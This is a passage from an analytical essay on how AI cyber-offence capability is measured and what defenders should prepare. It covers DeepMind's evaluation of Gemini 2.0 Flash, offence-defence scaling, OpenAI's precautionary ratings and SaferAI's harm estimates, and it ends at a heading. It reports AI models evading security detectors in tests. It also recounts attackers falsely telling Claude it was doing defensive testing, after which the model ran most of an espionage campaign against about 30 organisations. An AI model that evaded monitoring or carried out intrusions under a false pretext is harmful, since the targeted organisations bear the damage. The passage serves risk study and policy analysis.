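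| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 0.2% to 30% |

The intervals are wide and all overlap. The exploitation result is compatible with both a model that almost never succeeds at such tasks and one that solves nearly a third of them. Exploitation is an important bottleneck, so those two models would require very different preparations.

Rodriguez and colleagues based their most distinctive conclusion on the model's 40% score for operational security. They judged the model "moderately effective" at helping attackers keep their access undetected, and saw evasion as a threat that the field had underestimated. The detailed results support this conclusion less strongly than the 40% does. The six evasion challenges the model solved were variations on two tasks: searching a large file system for a flag and encrypting a large file system. When the model could see how the detector worked,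 it evaded simple process-based detection in 44% to 50% of attempts. Without that information, it succeeded in only 5% to 10%. Against Wazuh, a real security product, it succeeded in 10% of attempts with or without the information. Intruders can rarely read the detector's rules, so the lower figures are closer to a real attack.

Google DeepMind also suggests that the rate was higher because evasion tasks need fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, the model was better at short tasks and not especially good at hiding. Including evasion was still an advance, because these challenges had an automated defender that could catch the model.

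The model commonly failed in two ways. It made small syntax errors, such as using the wrong option or inventing a parameter, and it fell back on generic strategies or kept trying slight variations of one that had already failed. Small errors matter most in long tasks. A model that gets each command right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake has a 21% chance of getting through 30 commands. At 99%, the chance is 74%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability, so failures of this sort are not very reassuring.

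The published results are inconsistent. A longer version of the paper reports 12 solved challenges, with 6 of the 8 easy ones and none of the hard ones. But its list of individual successes has four easy challenges, four medium and one hard, plus the strawman tasks, which agrees with the count of 11. The discrepancy hardly changes the overall result, but it determines whether the model solved any hard challenges.

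Flynn and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. In the longer version, they add that it could neither carry out an attack from end to end nor significantly assist with a high-impact one. Both conclusions are reasonable for this model in this set-up. But they also wrote that "present-day AI models" were unlikely to enable breakthroughs on their own, and a trial of one model from the cheaper line can't establish that.

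### Was it the most comprehensive framework?

Rodriguez and colleagues believed their AI cyber risk evaluation framework was the most comprehensive published to date. Flynn and colleagues repeated the claim, arguing that the framework covers every phase of an attack and many types of threat, and draws on real-world data.

The framework has tests for all seven stages, a clear step beyond a collection of puzzles, but its coverage is uneven. It lists eight representative techniques for exploitation and three for installation, and its 50 challenges average only about seven per stage. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), an academic study published in April, sorted attacks on computer systems into the same seven steps and placed ATT&CK's techniques under them. It also considered attacks on users and went through defences step by step. The study came too late to disprove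 the March claim that the framework was the "most comprehensive", but whether the claim still held after April depended on what one counted.

The reliance on capture-the-flag challenges is harder to defend, because Rodriguez and colleagues criticise such challenges themselves. They point out that a company's network may have hundreds or thousands of connected machines, while a typical challenge has one, and that such artificial constraints can distort the measurement. They answer that the format can be adapted to different skills and can include complex tasks with many steps, and their network simulations do require the model to combine several skills. This meets part of the objection, but the trial still did not measure how a model performs against a large organisation with people defending it.

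The 12,000 real-world records cover only misuse of Google's own model, so they leave out attackers who used another company's model or an open-weight one, and any Google failed to notice. They also reflect what people tried to do with the weak models of the time. Someone's use of a model to polish a phishing email in 2024 tells us little about what that person would attempt with a system that could run the whole operation. The records are also of attempts, though the paper's abstract describes them as AI involvement in cyber incidents, which sounds more serious.

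Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that established frameworks such as ATT&CK were not designed for attackers who use AI. They write that their own approach closes this gap by identifying where AI could make an attack faster, cheaper or easier. This helps more with known techniques than with new ones, because their framework takes its stages from the kill chain and many of its techniques from ATT&CK. Anthropic found in 2026 that ATT&CK misses part of what AI-enabled attackers do.

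The team did only light elicitation, giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a basic set of tools and default settings, although their own review of earlier work covers stronger set-ups, including Google's Project Naptime. A determined attacker would use something closer to those. The low scores are therefore a lower bound on what the model could do, and the team's promise to continue evaluations does not make them an upper limit.

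The published accounts also differ on who wrote the challenges. In the abstract, Rodriguez and colleagues say they "identified and utilized externally developed" tests. In the body of one version, they say they partnered with Pattern Labs to develop 50 bespoke challenges, while in the longer version they thank external partners for contributing them. Flynn and colleagues say they "created" the benchmark. These accounts could all describe one collaboration in which Google specified the skills and Pattern Labs built the tasks. But a developer that shapes a test of its own model can make the test easier or harder, deliberately or not, so readers need to know how the work was divided.

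### Adding up the stages

Evaluators who test an attack stage by stage must then combine the results to estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The obvious method, multiplying the stages' chances of success, can give a very inaccurate estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies them for one type of attack and gets an 8.4% chance of completing it. Using evidence from tests of the whole attack, the paper estimates 60%, about seven times as high, for a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The paper presents the multiplication only as an illustration. It adapts its stage estimates from Barrett and colleagues (2025), who modelled ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, so part of the gap may come from inputs that are older than Mythos Preview.

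Part of it could also come from multiplying average success rates, which ignores that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. Suppose half of all networks are badly defended, and a model gets through each of the seven stages there 99% of the time. On the other half, it gets through each stage only 41% of the time. A tester who samples both kinds of network equally would find an average success rate of 70% at every stage, and multiplying the seven averages would give an 8% chance of completing the attack. The model would actually complete it on about 47% of networks, nearly all of them badly defended.

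Testing stages separately can also overstate a model's ability. A model might handle every stage in isolation and still fail to use a password on the fifth day that it found on the first. An evaluator therefore needs stage tests to find where a model helps and tests of the whole chain to find whether it can complete an attack.

### How others and Google used the framework

Other publications soon drew on parts of the framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapted its diagram of the attack chain from Rodriguez and colleagues. In February 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) set out rules for when a model should refuse a request. It credits Rodriguez and colleagues with using bottlenecks to identify gaps in testing. Its rules do not analyse bottlenecks, but they include two related measures: how far a request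 would advance an attack and how much skill the work requires.

AI companies already tended to model cyber threats with the kill chain and ATT&CK, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that a threat model should include explicit assumptions about the attacker's tools, skills and resources. Work on the framework's cost analysis progressed more slowly. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed bottleneck analysis and a structured dataset of past cyber operations among the foundational projects that researchers should take on. The dataset would help researchers estimate attack costs, because those estimates currently depend on the memory and judgement of a few specialists.

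Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, takes the method further, describing a threat model based on the cost of each of the seven stages. It replaces the seven archetypes with more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage, worms and attacks on critical infrastructure. This is a better selection for a company worried about severe harm, since common attacks are not necessarily the most damaging. For each case, one or two experts estimated the cost of every stage, and the team estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. With so few experts per case, one person's view could shift the result considerably.

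Google DeepMind also kept the tests, in a "key skills" benchmark motivated by the 2025 framework, and retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little information. The benchmark is meant to indicate how much attackers could expect a model to reduce their costs on average. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version. If these are the same 12 hard challenges as in the original trial, where Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one, the solve rate rose from 8% to 92% in about eight months. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the second version's 13 challenges end to end.

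Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had met the alert threshold for its first cyber level, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, but had not reached the level itself. That level requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The score of 0 out of 13 supports the decision somewhat, although with so few challenges the true success rate could be as high as 25%. The cost argument raises some doubt about the decision. If the danger lies in making expert work cheap, then a model that can do 11 out of 12 tasks at the level of an experienced professional may already have lowered the cost of some attacks, whether or not it can complete a longer one. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

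The results table in that report gives solved challenges but no cost score. Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini 4 also gives benchmark results, such as 42.0% for Gemini 4 Argon on ExploitGym, and no cost score, though a product page wouldn't normally include a risk estimate. Outsiders can track how many tasks each new model solves, but they still can't see how much cheaper Google thinks an attack has become.

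## 2025: The dispute over how much preparation is warranted

In 2025, researchers who agreed that AI would get better at hacking still disagreed about what to do in advance. How much to spend on defence depends on how much cheaper AI models make attacks, but also on how long defences take to build, how much defenders gain from the same models and what else the money could be spent on.

### Preparing before the capability arrives

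Flynn and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's framework as a way to choose and rank defences "before malicious actors can exploit AI". The case for acting that early is that defences take time to put in place. Many organisations already struggle to install patches quickly, because an update can require taking a system out of service and restarting it. If a hospital needs three years to replace its old equipment and gets one year's warning of a dangerous model, it is exposed for two years.

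Caleb Withers made a related case in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS (2025)). He found that AI had so far favoured defenders, who used it to respond to new threats at scale, but he expected more autonomous systems to threaten that advantage. He argued that attackers are limited by the human working time needed to plan and coordinate an operation well before they carry it out. AI systems at the time had only what CNAS called a "nascent" ability to run such operations alone, but they were improving quickly. If AI removes the limit on attackers' time, defenders' past advantage is weak evidence that they will keep it.

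*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites figures for that limit from a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart. Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, and vulnerability researchers stayed at the forefront for only about three years. Both figures suggest that people with these skills are scarce, as Rodriguez and colleagues assumed in their argument from cost.

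Many defences that take a long time to build are useful whichever attack comes first. A hospital that can update its software within a day, for example, is safer whatever flaw an AI system finds. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows what to prepare for, and that a government will pay for defences it doesn't need if it guesses the wrong date or kind of attack. The objection is stronger against defences built around one specific forecast, such as a detector for a type of malware that does not exist yet.

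### Resilience, and the difference between capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a rival view in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but deny that capability automatically becomes power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They want policy to focus on the step from capability to power.

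In cybersecurity, that step is getting past the victim's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing. An attacker might use a model to search social media, pick out targets and write personal messages, none of which is malicious in itself. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss attackers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

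They also argue that defenders gain from the same tools. A company can use them to find and fix flaws in its own systems before an attacker finds them. Google, for example, found potential problems in open-source software more effectively after adding language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. If developers train models to refuse such work, defenders lose a tool that determined attackers can still get by training their own models.

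However, defenders may be slow to use what they are given. Much of the essay is about how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Slow adoption may reassure people who worry about their jobs, but it weakens security, because a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it is released, well before a hospital can. The problem is worst for what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls trailing-edge organisations, which lag behind in technology and have few security staff.

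In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They acknowledged that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. They said their argument from slow adoption was about jobs, while their argument about misuse had always depended on the balance between attackers and defenders. They also accepted that AI might upset this balance, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. In a set of slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan is more optimistic about preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

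Their main evidence that society can adapt is historical. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers took down leading websites. The lasting response was to improve browsers and operating systems, patch faster and pay people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Fuzzers have also long found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools.

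This history is good evidence against restricting access, but weaker evidence that the next transition will be manageable. A fuzzer finds places where a program fails, but it does not write to an employee, steal a password and move through the network. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the earlier transition was painful and that government help might have reduced the harm, which is an argument for starting early. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes their view, arguing that gradual effects would not make AI similar to earlier technologies. But it says their policy conclusions may be right anyway, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous if AI is not normal.

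### How the balance changes with scale

Both views depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from better AI. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how the offence-defence balance (the relative ease of attacking and defending, for a particular kind of attack) changes when both sides invest more. They found that it can shift even if the ratio between the two sides' spending stays the same. Allan Dafoe later co-authored Google DeepMind's framework.

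Their model of zero-days starts with a system that contains *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker searches with effort *A* and the defender with effort *D*, and each unit of effort is expected to turn up one vulnerability until none are left. A vulnerability the attacker finds is a zero-day only if the defender has missed it. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is therefore:

*zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N*

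The first part of the formula is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The second column of the table applies the formula to a system with 10 vulnerabilities, with equal effort on both sides. The third column is an extension that is not in the paper, and counts all the vulnerabilities an attacker could use against an organisation that installs only half the available patches.

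| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Usable flaws if the victim installs half the patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching for software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further searching by both sides reduces the number of zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They treat better automated tools as an increase in both sides' effort, so AI could make security worse for some years and then better.

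The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several assumptions and found that the pattern still held. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, which makes the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, defenders win only if they find most of the flaws faster than developers create new ones. That may be difficult if AI also greatly increases the amount of code in use.

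The third column shows a more practical limit. An organisation that installs half its patches never reaches the point where more searching helps it. Its number of usable flaws keeps rising, and reaches 5 when defenders as a group have found every flaw. So more searching could make Google or Microsoft safer while a small water company that runs their software gets less safe every year.

The model also omits deception, which Garfinkel and Dafoe left for later work. Their result depends on saturation, meaning that the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. They doubted this was possible in missile defence, where they expected growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. Phishing may be similar, because there is no finite list of ways to deceive an employee.

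Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a broader approach in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design the network and can monitor it. He then considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument, and called the results preliminary.

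He concluded that defining a single overall balance is probably neither feasible nor useful. For example, AI might make every cyber activity cheaper. Defenders spend much more than attackers, so they would save more money, but attackers might use their savings to attack more often. This could lead to more stolen data but fewer long shutdowns, and whether that favours offence depends on which harm one cares about.

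In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) gives two main conditions for defenders to gain more from AI than attackers: AI must do defensive work reliably, and defenders must keep up with the discovery of new flaws and methods of attack. Reliability matters more to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can often succeed despite failing nine times out of ten, but a hospital cannot install patches that break its systems one time in ten. If defenders meet both conditions, they can also slow attackers down, for example by limiting suspicious connections or requiring a person to approve the deletion of critical files. They can run large models on their own servers, while an intruder has to keep computing and data transfers small to avoid detection.

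Lohn's conditions identify some measures worth funding, but they don't establish how much to spend, and by the time the balance can be measured it may be too late to change it. He recommends rewarding AI developers for reliability over novelty and funding live patching, which updates a system without a restart. He also recommends provable security, which uses mathematical proofs to rule out whole classes of flaw. Such proofs currently exist only for a few small pieces of software and hardware. They would be most valuable if AI became very good at finding new vulnerabilities.

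In his May 2025 brief, he thought that defence in depth, the practice of placing several barriers in an attacker's way, looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, he was warning that AI-assisted hacking could break it down, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) reports that experts consulted that year thought attackers had the advantage for the time being, but that investment in better, AI-supported security could reverse it. Their view would fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, although it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

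### Fixing the basics first

In the misuse that Rodriguez and colleagues catalogued, attackers asked Google's model to explain publicly reported vulnerabilities, improve fraudulent business emails, help with scripts and supply commands for managing a Windows network. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the models of the time mostly added speed and scale. If so, the evidence also supports a simpler conclusion than theirs, that an organisation may gain more from ordinary precautions than from forecasting what AGI will do. These precautions include installing patches, requiring a second proof of identity besides a password and keeping backups. In the Target breach, attackers got into the network with just a stolen login.

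An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this argument. Without basic precautions, attackers would break into one industry's systems 100 times a year, 90 times through known flaws, stolen passwords and deceptive emails, and 10 times through zero-days. Basic precautions stop 80% of the 90, or 72 break-ins. If AI triples the number that use zero-days, the precautions still stop 72 out of 120. If AI raises that number to 200, they still stop 72, but that is only about a quarter of the 290 break-ins, so they are no longer enough.

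The main weakness of the view that basic security precautions are enough is that the recorded misuse involved only weak models, and patching quickly cannot stop an attack on a flaw that has no patch. Defenders of this view can reply that basic precautions reduce the damage from new attacks too. Backups help against ransomware however the intruder got in, and dividing a network into separate parts limits how far any intruder can go.

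Another problem is that many organisations still don't follow this advice after hearing it for years. Tech Policy Press' *Project Kaleidoscope* argues that free tools are not enough for poorly resourced community organisations, which lack the staff to use them. It cites a Cyber Readiness Institute study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone. The utilities that sought a coach may have been more motivated to begin with, but the result suggests that basic security needs a budget for people as well as software.

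People who expect a sharp rise in AI capability can support the same measures. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that malicious actors will soon have models that can find previously unseen vulnerabilities. Because of this forecast, it urges organisations to start with basic patching and then install AI systems that monitor for attacks and repair flaws quickly.

### A rule for deciding when to prepare

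A simple decision rule shows what the dispute is about. Prepare now if:

*probability that defences would otherwise come too late × loss avoided > extra cost of preparing now*

The probability is the chance that a dangerous capability arrives before defences are ready, if defenders wait for a clear warning before they start preparing. The loss avoided is the harm that early preparation would prevent in that case. It excludes harm that would happen even with early preparation and harm that ordinary defences would stop.

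A hypothetical programme to protect water companies costs $2 billion and takes three years. All figures below are invented, and the labels do not refer to particular authors.

| | Probability of being too late | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Cost | Prepare now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |
| Pessimist | 40% | $20 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
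| Believer in defensive AI | 40% | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | $2 billion | No |

The optimist and the pessimist disagree only about the probability. They would make the same decision if they agreed on whether it is above 10%, and better tests of AI models could help them agree. The believer in defensive AI accepts the pessimist's forecast but expects water companies to protect themselves with the same technology, which would leave much less harm for the programme to prevent. Settling this disagreement would take evidence on whether water companies install patches and use AI tools, which more model tests would not provide. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the believer in defensive AI than to the optimist because they expect capabilities to keep rising, though they might well support the programme in this example.

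The rule also shows why faster defences reduce the need for forecasts. If a clear warning is equally likely to come at any point in the four years before the capability arrives, three quarters of warnings come too late for defences that take three years, but only a quarter come too late for defences that take one. Shortening the time from three years to one would cut the pessimist's 40% to about 13%, and the expected benefit of starting early from $8 billion to about $2.7 billion. This is a good argument for Lohn's live patching, which would let defenders wait longer before committing money to a particular threat.

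Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI risk. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A policy's effects are also uncertain in both direction and size, and it is unclear how to quantify the harm of restricting liberty. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

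These are good reasons not to treat the formula's result as precise, but weaker reasons not to use it at all, because anyone who decides to wait is implicitly judging that the expected benefit is below the cost. The formula can also be used to find the break-even probability. With $20 billion at stake and a cost of $2 billion, it is enough to judge whether the probability is more than 10%, without estimating it exactly.

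This calculation also shows why their preferred policies appeal to people with different forecasts. If the water programme also prevents $1.5 billion of ordinary crime, its net cost falls to $0.5 billion. All three people in the table would then pay for it, since even the optimist expects a benefit of $1 billion.

### What over-preparation costs

The cost side of the rule includes harms such as false alarms, as well as the price of the defences. If 10 of 200 new models were dangerous, a test that caught 90% of the dangerous ones but also flagged 10% of the harmless ones would raise 28 alarms, 19 of them false. Each false alarm could delay a useful product or lead a utility to shut down a system as a precaution. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to act on a real one.

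Restrictions on models can hurt defenders directly. A hospital's security team needs a model to look for flaws in the hospital's own software, but an attacker would make the same request. If the model refuses, the attacker may switch to an open-weight or stolen model, while the hospital follows the rules and goes without one. How much this matters depends on how good the alternatives are. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. On that estimate, a restriction is justified only if defenders can do something useful in those months.

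Mandatory testing favours large companies. A $5 million evaluation is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned instead with policies such as licences and bans on open-weight models, which they call nonproliferation. They expect these policies to concentrate the market, so that many products rely on the same few models and share their weaknesses. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. With fewer companies, fewer researchers would also have the access needed to study the models' safety.

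Finally, emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. Their main precedent is encryption, where the US government restricted software exports and proposed compulsory access to private messages. It gave up the restrictions after court rulings and policy changes, and encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

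Most of these drawbacks come from restricting models rather than strengthening defences. A programme that replaces old equipment in hospitals can waste money, but it does not deny anyone a tool or shut out small developers. The objections to over-preparation therefore apply much more strongly to licences than to the kind of defensive planning that Flynn and colleagues proposed.

### Measures that do not depend on the forecast

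Measures such as faster patching, stronger authentication, practical help for small organisations and rewards for people who report flaws make sense on all four views. They reduce ordinary crime now and would also help against more capable models. Rehearsals make sense too, because an exercise costs little compared with a new network and would be useful in any serious attack. Lohn suggests that operators of critical systems practise for a sudden flood of new vulnerabilities, including who would decide to switch a system off.

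Early-warning systems are also less controversial than the dispute suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor list them with incident reporting and whistleblower protection as measures that help however AI develops. They are sceptical of benchmark scores, which they think tend to overstate a model's real-world effects, and want more research on how attackers use AI. Their objection is to what governments might do with a test result, and a cost-based test that helps defenders set priorities is compatible with their approach.

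The value of other measures depends on who is right. Licences for powerful models and bans on open-weight releases make sense only if attackers would gain much more than defenders and the restrictions would hold for long enough to matter. Encouraging open releases, which Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour, makes sense if defenders benefit but is otherwise dangerous. Rebuilding large amounts of software to be provably secure would be hard to justify if attackers kept relying on stolen passwords, but it could be the best use of resources if AI made new vulnerabilities easy to find.

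Short delays before a release fall in between. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that testing before deployment under voluntary commitments could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. This is close to what supporters of full preparation would want from an early warning, provided that defenders use the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments have invested little in resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few AI companies on its own authority. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing. Members of Congress had recently written a letter urging the government to coordinate better on cyber risks, but had done nothing more so far.

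## Winter 2025–2026: From test scores to estimates of harm

OpenAI's models nearly tripled their capture-the-flag scores between August and November 2025. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, OpenAI still rated the November model below its High cyber threshold but expected models to cross it soon. In December, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan and evaluate "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability", as quoted by Axios, without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

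The meaning of High had also changed since 2023. Under OpenAI's revised framework, as given in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models' Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers* quotes the December post, which describes High differently and includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting is a lower bar than automating, so a model could meet the December description without meeting the framework's.

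### Acting without proof

OpenAI also rated its next coding model below High in the *GPT-5.2-Codex system card*. In February 2026, it treated a launch as High for the first time. The system card for that model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

This is precautionary classification, which reverses the burden of proof. The developer treats a model as having reached a threshold unless testing can rule that out. Suppose the threshold is a 20% chance of completing a simulated attack, and a model fails all ten of its runs. The developer still can't rate the model below the threshold, as it could if it were waiting for proof of the ability, because the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate reaches about 30%. The model would have to fail 17 runs in a row to bring the top of the interval below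 20%.

An outside test of GPT-5.3-Codex by the security company Irregular produced this kind of ambiguous result. The model did well on bounded tasks, such as spotting a misconfigured system, but badly on long-range planning and evasion, and it completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating conservative. But Irregular also judged that the model eased bottlenecks, especially in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That finding supports the rating, because the revised High threshold is about removing bottlenecks.

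Precaution makes sense when missing a danger would do much more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex were fairly mild. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. A hospital's security team whose work looked suspicious would still get an assistant, though a weaker one, and OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced defenders to advise it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, the head of the security company ThreatAware took the warning as a reason to concentrate on basic protections.

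The rule has two weaknesses. If a developer treats every new model as High, defenders can no longer use the rating to identify which model is a real advance. Also, no finite set of tests can rule an ability out completely, so "cannot rule out" needs a limit. A developer that would act on a 20% chance but not on a 1% chance is already using a probability threshold, even if it doesn't publish one.

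### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In November, while OpenAI was preparing for what its next models might do, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a campaign that used one of Anthropic's existing products. Anthropic had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

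The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), some of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic banned the accounts. The law firm Paul, Weiss, summarising Anthropic's report in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, says the attackers falsely told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test, and that it then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own.

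That percentage is hard to interpret. Paul, Weiss apply it to the whole operation, but Jackson and colleagues apply it to "tactical operations", which would leave out decisions such as whom to attack. Its meaning also depends on what it counts. If people supplied only 10% to 20% of the working time, and their time limited how much the group could do, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. If the figure is a share of the commands typed, it is much less informative, because a person might spend longer on one decision than the model spends on a thousand commands.

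The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company could see activity on its service that outsiders could not, but it was also describing its own product, shortly after arguing that AI had become useful for cyber operations. News reports and legal summaries that repeat its account are not independent confirmation. The case is good evidence that attackers were using autonomous agents by September 2025, something AISI's Ghanem had hardly seen in February. It is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because "some of about 30" could mean three or fifteen.

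Jackson and colleagues compare the campaign with an earlier case from 2025, also reported by Anthropic, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. They conclude that in less than a year the threat had moved from AI that assists people to autonomous agents. Two cases reported by one company cannot establish a trend, particularly when one attacker was a lone criminal and the other a state-sponsored group. They do show that AI can help attackers in two ways, by giving the criminal skills he lacked and by giving the state group labour, but they don't show how much harm to expect next year.

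### From a scenario to a sum of money

In work led by the non-profit SaferAI, Murray and colleagues tried to use test scores to estimate all three parts of expected harm: the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage each success does. Their method starts with a scenario that combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They considered using Google DeepMind's seven archetypes as the types of attack but found that some did not describe a complete attack. Phishing, for instance, is only one step.

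In one of the nine scenarios, ransomware groups of about ten people with around $1 million in resources attack companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application. They copy each company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom.

The next step is to estimate a baseline, the yearly harm if AI gave attackers no significant help. The team estimated that 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery. Together, these figures give a baseline of about $102 million a year.

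The researchers divide the attack into tactics from ATT&CK to estimate each step's chance of success. The example below compresses these tactics into three steps, with invented probabilities chosen to give the same 6.4%. The figures for attackers with AI are also invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 30% |
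| Chance of then spreading through the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then encrypting the data | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of completing the attack | 6.4% | 12% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $102 million | $288 million |

Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. AI multiplies the number of attempts by 1.5 and the probability of success by almost 1.9, so it multiplies the harm by 2.8.

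The second column uses the test scores. The researchers chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench; the latter contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that a model could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. For each quantity, such as the chance of breaking in, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert.

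A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves the differences between optimists and pessimists. Suppose one expert's best guesses are those in the table, and another expects 20 groups, 400 attempts per group, a 24% chance of success and $1 million of harm from each success. The second expert's total is $1.92 billion, and the average of the two totals is about $1.1 billion, which matches neither expert's estimate. The spread of results is therefore at least as informative as the average.

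### What the nine scenarios suggested

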